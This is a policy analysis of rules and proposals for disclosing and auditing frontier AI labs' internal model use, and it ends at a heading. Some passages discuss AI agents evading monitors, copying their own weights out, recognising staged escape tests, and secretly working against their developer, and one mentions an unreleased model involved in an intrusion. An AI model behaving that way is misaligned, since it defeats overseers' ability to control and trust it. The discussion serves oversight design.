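President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that created a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models and giving the government early access to those with advanced hacking capabilities. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, OpenAI confirmed it would take part. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, called the scheme's 30-day review period a "reasonable compromise". But he thought the more important question was what the government would learn about internal deployment, since Anthropic's staff had Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it. Dean Ball, who had left the White House by then, opposed the order. He thought it prepared the way for a licensing system and objected that the government was keeping the details secret.

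The administration finished the rules for these reviews on 1 August. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, it previewed them to selected technology companies that month and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the rules. Secrecy favours the large developers, because companies that know what reviewers look for can prepare earlier. It also makes the reviews hard for outsiders to judge. The reviews are for models on their way to public release, so a company that never releases a model may never face a review.

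On 29 September Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. It isn't yet clear whether the auditors will examine models that a company uses only internally.

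An executive order from the same day told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order didn't change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), so it creates no new duties for developers.

### Bills in Congress

The most ambitious federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would create disclosure rules similar to California's and New York's. It would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, $100 million a year and the job of licensing private auditors.

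Frontier developers would regularly have to hire one of these auditors to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks and whether those frameworks were good enough to deal with catastrophic risks. The draft didn't oblige companies to follow the auditor's advice, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would. That would go well beyond SB 53, under which a company can comply by keeping to a weak framework.

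In return, the draft would block state laws on the "development" of AI models for three years but allow laws on their "deployment". Internal use doesn't clearly belong to either category. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company. If Congress used the same definition, rules on internal use would count as development rules, and states couldn't strengthen them during that time. The federal disclosure rules would then need to cover internal use at least as well as the state laws do.

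Transformer predicted that opposition from House Democrats and doubts among Republican leaders would stop the bill. In November, Carnegie's study still described federal policy as unsettled.

An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. It would also forbid companies that didn't cooperate from deploying their models. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so the ban wouldn't deter a company with no plans to release its model from refusing to cooperate.

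| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Federal review scheme | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covers a model used only internally?** | Disputed; probably yes for a systemic-risk model in use in the EU | Yes | Yes, if the company develops or uses it partly in New York | Probably not | Unclear until the standards appear |
| **From when?** | On Apollo's reading, the first internal use in the EU after testing | The start of training above 10²⁶ operations | Before development or use in New York | Before public release | 31 December 2026 for hiring auditors |
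| **Main duties** | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the weights | Publish a framework, send quarterly summaries, report incidents in 15 days | Register, publish a framework, send quarterly summaries, report incidents in 72 hours | Testing and early government access | Internal safety teams and outside auditors |
| **Who enforces it?** | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general | Voluntary | Voluntary |
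| **Largest fine** | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None | None |
| **Status on 5 December 2026** | In force, with fines since August | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Rules complete since August | Signed; deadlines still to come |

### Unclear scope

In January 2026 Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in these laws and bills. Companies could argue that a law didn't apply to internal use, the required assessments couldn't keep up with models that change constantly, and regulators had no independent way to find out what companies were using.

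California and New York have done the most to narrow the first gap, because their laws mention internal use. A company can't claim that the state has no say over internal use, though it can still dispute when that use becomes "extensive". California could narrow the gap further by publishing examples of extensive use, such as letting a model start training runs without human approval.

In the EU, the Commission's documents make it harder for a company to argue that a systemic-risk model is exempt merely because it is internal. Companies can still argue for exemptions based on research or location. The gap for unreleased models is clearest in the federal review scheme, which is newer than the paper, because that scheme links review to public release.

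### Assessments that fall behind

At the recent rate of progress, Anthropic's models improve between quarterly summaries by more than the average gap between its internal and public models. A developer could start using a new model just after one summary and have a better one before the next.

The EU's Code of Practice deals with this more directly. Signatories must reassess a model after certain changes to its training, the computing power it uses to answer, or its tools and permissions. They must also update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe a change has materially undermined their earlier case for the model's safety, though each company makes that judgment about its own model.

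SB 53 and the RAISE Act also leave this judgment to developers, but make them publish their criteria, so outsiders can at least point out weak ones. The Commission's rule that later versions count as the same model stops a company from escaping its duties by renaming a checkpoint, but it doesn't set a date for the next assessment.

### Regulators who can't see inside

A regulator can demand documents about a model only if it knows the model exists. New York's register will identify developers, but officials already know most of the few companies that train frontier models. They are much less likely to know which models those companies are using, as the federal government's late discovery of Mythos showed.

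The quarterly summaries should reveal more, but they don't have to include the test results behind them, and neither state's law provides an independent way to check them. A developer that makes a materially false statement about its risks breaks California's law, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Proving a violation would probably take an employee's testimony or access to the company's records. New York is less likely to get that testimony because its act has no whistleblower protections.

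Outside audits are the most important change since January. Illinois' SB 315 requires auditors to check whether companies follow their own frameworks, and the draft federal bill would also have them judge the frameworks themselves. The six companies in the September accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of the year. An audit can close much of the third gap if the auditor gets a full list of the company's internal models and can examine the tests behind its summaries. If the company decides which models to show, the auditor will depend on it for information, as regulators do now.

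## What developers would report, and to whom

California's quarterly summaries are the closest thing to a regular official account of unreleased models, but the law lets companies decide most of what goes in them. Several groups have proposed fuller reports, though they disagree about what should trigger a report, what it should contain, who should read it, how soon it should arrive and what the reader may do in response.

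### What triggers a report

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes that a company report on any internal system riskier than everything it has released. The system might be more capable, lack the usual refusals, or reason in a form people can't read.

The company then checks whether its last safety case still holds. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. If a new model or a serious incident has undermined the argument, the company has 14 days to send the regulator an updated one. Otherwise it reports every three months, which should catch small changes that have added up to a big one.

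In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies report after any significant change in how they use their internal models, and at least every 90 days. Companies would also have to report each new kind of sensitive work, even if they think the existing safety case covers it. Without that rule, a company could put its model in charge of grading other models' safety tests without telling anyone.

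*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets the shortest deadline. It would require developers to file a report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI has automated their research. ARI adapted this from US securities law, which requires public companies to file quarterly accounts and announce major events within days. ARI published the blueprint while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out how the government should deal with AI developers, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

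If Anthropic had been required to report giving its staff access to Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the report would have been due on 2 March under the four-day rule or 10 March under the 14-day rule. Under California's quarterly schedule, it could have come as late as May. Even the four-day deadline falls after employees have started using the model, so such a report can't prevent harm in the first days of use.

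Event-based reports also depend on the company admitting that something important has happened. In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and courts have applied that test for decades. Research automation has no equivalent test. As with checkpoints, a company could also advance in small steps and call none of them material, unless it had to compare each one with its last filing. A quarterly report would be due whether or not the company considered anything material.

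The blueprint's scope may be a bigger problem. It covers developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. According to 机器之心's Chinese-language report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in early December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ operations, and many had taken far less. One larger training run would be enough to require Anthropic to file reports on automation. But the blueprint applies its safety standards to covered models, so many Claude models might not be subject to them.

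ARI expects the threshold to go out of date and wants the regulator to adjust it and eventually replace it with a test of capability. Delaney and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing an internal model with what the company already sells. But under their approach, a company that releases a riskier product has less to report about its internal models.

### What a report contains

Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do privileged tasks, meaning work that shapes a company's research or core systems, such as writing training data or testing other models. They include models that the company also sells, because a public model can do just as much damage if the company lets it change the training code. The table gives one item from each of their four categories.

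| Category | Example of an item | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking | Outsiders learn about a jump in ability before release | Rivals learn about a new model early and may speed up |
| Usage | The share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how far an error or sabotage might spread | Rivals learn how the company organises its research |
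| Safety measures | How the company tested whether a model could fool its monitors | Outside experts can spot weaknesses the company missed | A thief or a misbehaving model learns how to avoid the monitors |
| Governance | How many employees can use internal models, and how senior they are | Outsiders can see how few people control a powerful model | Weak controls embarrass the company, which may stop examining them closely |

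There is some evidence that sharing safety measures helps. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

If companies won't report everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items they consider useful and fairly safe to disclose. A company would explain which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models broadly differ from its public ones, what safety measures it uses, and what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews. Only the last is a number that someone could check against the company's records. A company could cover the other three truthfully in a few general paragraphs and reveal very little.

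The share of changes that experts review can greatly affect their chance of finding harmful ones. Suppose AI agents make 2,000 changes to the pipeline in a week, ten of them harmful, and experts review a random 5 percent. Even if the experts recognise every harmful change they see, they have only about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If they review half the changes, the chance is about 99.9 percent. A high review rate helps little if the reviewers are rushing, so ARI would also have companies report whether people can intervene before the company uses an AI's work, and whether they have enough time and information to check it.

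Delaney and colleagues want the company to report facts and also to argue that a model won't cause serious harm on its own initiative and that an employee won't use it to do so. Each argument covers means, motive and opportunity. For example, a company might claim that its research agent won't copy its own weights to an outside computer. It could show that the agent is bad at hacking (means), that it behaved well when staff staged a chance to escape (motive), and that the network blocks large transfers (opportunity).

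Delaney and colleagues ask for all three kinds of evidence because any one of them can fail. The hacking results will stop being reassuring as models improve, the agent may have recognised the staged escape as a test, and the network may have a security hole. They expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run, although motive is the hardest to measure.

They also want each report to give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and to explain any missing evidence. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether the company skipped a pointless test or left out a result it disliked.

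The company only has to show that internal use adds little to the risk from AI that is already public. This is reasonable for a single report, but the standard becomes looser as public models become more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues worry about a similar excuse, in which companies defend their own controls by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones.

### Measuring how much of the research AI does

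Delaney and colleagues list several possible measures of automated AI R&D. A company could report how much computing power it uses for experiments that AI designed and coded, compared with experiments that people did. It could compare its spending on AI for research with its researchers' salaries, or report the share of its own software tasks that a model can complete. It could give AI agents, people and mixed teams the same research tasks and compare the results.

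AI's apparent share of research can depend heavily on how it is measured. Suppose a company runs 900 small experiments designed by AI and 100 large ones designed by people, and the large ones use 90 percent of the computing power. AI designed 90 percent of the experiments, but those experiments used only 10 percent of the computing power. Comparing spending on agents with salaries has a different flaw, because the ratio rises whenever agents use more computing power, even if they accomplish no more. Trials on matched tasks are more informative, but they take time and leave out work that is hard to turn into a test.

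Companies can also ask their staff how much faster AI makes them. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report the wording of the questions, how they chose the respondents, and how long respondents spent on each answer, as a sign of how carefully they thought about it.

ARI would rely mainly on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI replaced, would only supplement them. This is sensible because auditors can compare computing figures with logs but have no similar record for checking estimates. The regulator would still have to define "autonomous", and companies might interpret it differently. Quarterly changes in one company's figures are therefore likely to be more reliable than comparisons between companies.

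### Who reads the reports and what they can do

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a federal blueprint, gives the main role to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that responded to the July letter in which AI company employees asked for tools to pace AI development, does the same.

| | ARI | OpenAI | IFP |
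|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Every quarter, and within four business days of a material change | Yearly audits and periodic technical assessments | No schedule for research data; supports bills with periodic risk reports and 72-hour incident reports |
| **Data on automated research** | Compulsory | Developers share measurements with CAISI, and certified outsiders check them | Voluntary |
| **Main readers** | The regulator; the public gets safety summaries and a yearly overview | CAISI; the public gets redacted safety reports | The public, except for especially sensitive details |
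| **What the government may do** | Examine the company, require more reporting and, in an emergency, halt work | Recommend safeguards but not block a release | Advise officials and companies |

ARI would require companies to hand over data on automated research but would keep most of it confidential. IFP wants companies to publish this data voluntarily. IFP would require disclosure only for risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave.

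IFP argues that leading companies in the United States and China already understand most of the general science, so publishing it wouldn't change who is ahead. It also argues that the public's interest in the details of each company's automation outweighs commercial objections. That seems a good argument for requiring companies to report the data, but IFP doesn't propose a requirement. ARI replies, in effect, that companies have an incentive to keep this evidence private, so a voluntary system will lack it when it matters most. ARI's position is stronger for the few figures a regulator needs every quarter, while voluntary publication suits wider scientific questions, such as how much each stage of training contributes to progress.

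OpenAI's proposal asks companies to report critical incidents "involving deployed models". If "deployed" means released, the requirement would not have covered the unreleased prototype that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion the following month. ARI avoids the ambiguity by defining deployment to include internal use.

Two federal bills that IFP describes would cover internal models. The FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would require a report when an internal model shows, "when unprompted", that it can substantially speed up or automate AI research. The words "when unprompted" could exclude the ordinary case, in which staff tell an agent to do the research.

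A regulator must also be able to act on the reports it receives. Under ARI's blueprint, a worrying report could lead to an examination of the company's internal records. In an emergency, senior officials could order a halt to development or internal use, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. OpenAI would leave release decisions with the developer, which would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

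Companies that expect to be punished for reporting problems will be tempted not to look for them. ARI would punish knowingly false statements and missing records, but never a truthful disclosure by itself. It would also protect companies that correct their own errors in good faith. These rules would reduce that temptation, though an honest report could still lead to an unwelcome examination.

Reading the reports wouldn't take a huge agency, since if there are five to ten frontier companies, they would file only 20 to 40 quarterly reports a year. Hiring people who can tell when a report is wrong would be harder. IFP recommends a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year, based on an earlier plan for 184 staff, and wants some of the staff to work inside the companies. It also wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior official so that warnings aren't delayed.

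### What OpenAI's loss record revealed

In November 2026 OpenAI voluntarily published the pretraining loss of its models, including one it hadn't released (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Companies rarely share this kind of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that it would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

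Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = the average of −ln(p) over the whole passage.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

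*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used the formula above, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose from about 40 to 47 percent. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

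Outsiders learned most from how fast loss fell. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate but about one year at the new rate. At the new rate, a further fall to 0.70 would take less than five months.

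The record also helped to settle an argument about whether pretraining had stopped yielding gains. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the record as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that the gains had continued. But thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years must have come mostly from later training and from teaching models to reason before answering. The big improvements in pretraining began with GPT-5.3, and the unreleased model was further ahead still.

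These conclusions depend on a small test set taken from OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, which thezvi doubted but couldn't rule out. A change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens may also have distorted the older figures.

Anthropic replied with its own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it alone, partly because it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, the developer rewards the model for good work, and the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss can therefore have very different abilities. Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, from August, September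 and November, as 机器之心 reported. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

Outsiders thus learned that both companies had better models than they were selling, and roughly how fast they were improving, but not how the companies had achieved this or whether the models were dangerous. They also can't tell from the two curves who is ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work* (Faisal, 2026) explained that only the shapes are comparable, because each company tests on its own data in its own units.

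Under voluntary disclosure, two rivals published within two weeks, but each chose what to measure and when. A regulator could fix part of this by running every company's models on the same secret text and measuring loss per byte, which doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens.

### Public, confidential and delayed disclosure

A loss curve reveals little about how to build a model, so a developer loses fairly little by publishing it. Other information is harder to publish. Suppose a company uses a monitoring program to watch its research agents, and its security staff stage 100 attempts to get past it. In a public report, the company might say that it monitors its agents and tests the monitor regularly, which would be true whether the monitor missed one attempt or fifty.

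In a confidential report, the company could add that the monitor missed seven attempts. A regulator could compare that number with the previous quarter's and ask for the test records. A description of the seven successful attempts would most help an expert trying to improve the monitor, but it would also help a thief or an AI agent trying to avoid it. The company could leave the description out of the report and let the expert read it on company premises.

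Delaney and colleagues would similarly publish summaries about misbehaving models but put details about dangerous insiders in a confidential annex, because a list of access rules and background checks would help someone get around them. They also warn companies to consider whether a misbehaving AI could read a report.

Confidential reports also have drawbacks. Scientists can't check the conclusions, legislators may not learn that a law is out of date, and the public has to trust officials who may be too close to the companies. Rivals that want to maintain a mutual slowdown also need a way to tell whether the others are complying. The yearly overview that ARI proposes would help a little, but when there are few companies, an average can reveal information about individual ones. If one of five companies raises the share of its research that AI does from 20 to 70 percent, the average rises by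 10 points, and each of the other four knows that it didn't cause the increase.

Delayed publication works well for information that soon loses its commercial value. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators immediately how an internal model is related to public ones, and telling the public after a short delay. At the recent rate of progress on Anthropic's capability index, six-month-old scores would be about 14 points out of date, nearly three times the company's average internal lead, so a competitor would learn little from them about the company's current position. In the monitoring example, the company could publish the miss rate once it had fixed the weaknesses, much as security researchers publish a software flaw after the maintainer has had time to patch it.

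The delay needs a fixed end, because a company allowed to wait until a model's release would never have to publish anything about a model it keeps for itself. Delay also protects training methods less, since they can stay useful for years. The most workable arrangement is probably for companies to publish incidents and review rates promptly and capability scores after a few months, and to share training methods and monitor details only with people who need them to check the company's claims.

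### Trade secrets

Companies will often object that a report contains trade secrets. Under US law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it. A method for training a frontier model would usually qualify. The owner can sue someone who steals the method, but not a rival who discovers it independently. Winning a lawsuit doesn't make a published method secret again, so companies care a lot about who reads their reports.

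Giving a trade secret to a regulator in confidence doesn't normally end its protection. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. ARI would rely on this exemption, which is broad. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when a company normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An AI company might claim confidentiality for much information that wouldn't help a competitor, such as how often its monitors fail.

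OpenAI's blueprint would let companies redact trade secrets and proprietary information from their public reports. Anthropic already redacts parts of its own reports. A regulator could limit excessive redaction by requiring companies to give it the full text and a reason for each redaction.

Congress could also decide in advance that some results must become public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether the government owed a company compensation for revealing pesticide data the company had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Court held that the government might have to pay if the law guaranteed confidentiality when the company submitted the data, but not if the law already allowed disclosure. Before companies file any AI reports, the law should therefore specify what the government will publish from them.

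## What outside inspectors can see

An inspector can ask for the records behind a company's report on an unreleased model and question the people who did the work, while a regulator who only reads the report depends on what the company chose to write. The most thorough published example of such an inspection is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from AI.

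### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

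Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, and forecasts for a future model. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) writes that the dates when most employees could first use each model were among the most useful details. With those dates, METR could put a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

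METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't rerun Anthropic's tests on them. That matters less for measuring the pace of research than for judging whether a model is safe, because the pace is measured from a series of scores and one wrong score changes it only a little. But METR had to assume that Anthropic's numbers were accurate. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

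### Twice as fast, within wide limits

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

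| Calculation | Rate after October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed across the test tasks, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as it would have made in about 13 months at its earlier pace, while 2.9 would mean nearly three years' worth.

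METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks alone don't settle this, and Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of them. METR's preference for a figure near 2 therefore rests partly on evidence that the public can't see.

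Including recent unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace, but the internal models make that hard to believe.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to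 skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal Slack polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) checked whether the figure was at least compatible with a doubling of overall progress in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

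Progress comes from using more training compute and from finding better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra then assumed that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, which gives

speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour).

Researchers would therefore have to work about four to nine times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra raised the figure to about ten. That is close to what the staff reported, and between Redwood Research's estimate of five and the factor of 40 that Anthropic's earlier reasoning implied. She stressed that her figure could be much too high or much too low.

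METR did not find that AI was improving itself without people. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how quickly algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some of the removals hard to describe without revealing some of the removed information.

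Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

Companies have a reasonable concern that a rival could catch up if it learned which methods were working. In the race models, a smaller lead leaves less time for precautions. But a company could also use its right to withhold text to hide a weakness, and a reader can't tell from the gap which reason the company had.

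Readers can study the AECI scores, but they have to take METR's word that the hidden evidence supports a figure near 2 and that AI caused most of the recent increase. They also have to trust METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a finding Lorica (2026) highlights in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same documents might have arrived at a different number.

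Redaction affected METR's other investigations less. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR said that, apart from a few exceptions it marked, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The pace of research is harder to report on, because the best evidence for it is also what competitors most want to know.

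Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that inspectors should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only their verdicts. Companies could then copy each other's safety practices, which are hard for them to discuss privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry could form their own views. Everyone could judge the inspectors, so a company would gain less by hiring a friendly one. The November assessment falls well short of this standard, and METR itself wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

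Someone with legal authority could still read the full version. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed.

### Public and private versions of a risk report

Private access also lets an inspector compare what a company tells the public with what it believes. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

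METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was true of the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. METR's own estimates three months later ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference of 0.03 between 1.97 and two means very little.

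The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra read the November assessment as evidence that Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold by then. That same week, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

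In the August report, Anthropic still disclosed to the public that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

In May, METR had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because there was no public sign that the model had automated a whole field of research.

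METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, even though AI could speed up research a great deal before research was fully automated. By November this objection looked well founded, since METR estimated that research had accelerated while people were still doing much of the work.

### Independence without authority

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared evaluators such as METR to the supervisors who work inside banks. On 15 October, two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six people received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic could still require some redactions.

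Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought many of these ties would disqualify a financial auditor.

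METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the assessment team. That person declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. METR is stricter about funding, accepting none from AI companies and refusing donations from employees of frontier developers. The UK's AI Security Institute is among its funders, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help, according to METR.

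The published findings don't suggest that METR was lenient with Anthropic. It called the February evidence inadequate, and in November it publicly questioned Anthropic's view of its own threshold. But Gyges is right about authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their report, and a regulator can order the bank to change. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that risk might lead even an honest inspector to soften a report.

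### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. Apollo can test selected unreleased models and checkpoints, which METR didn't do in its assessment of Anthropic. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed.

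OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

The rule about interviews protects OpenAI from a careless remark by someone who doesn't know the whole story. It also lets management influence what may be the most candid evidence. METR's account of Anthropic relied on interviews to interpret the numbers, and a company could weaken such an account by declining to confirm the awkward parts.

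Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that the agreements fell short of a September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

### Government testers

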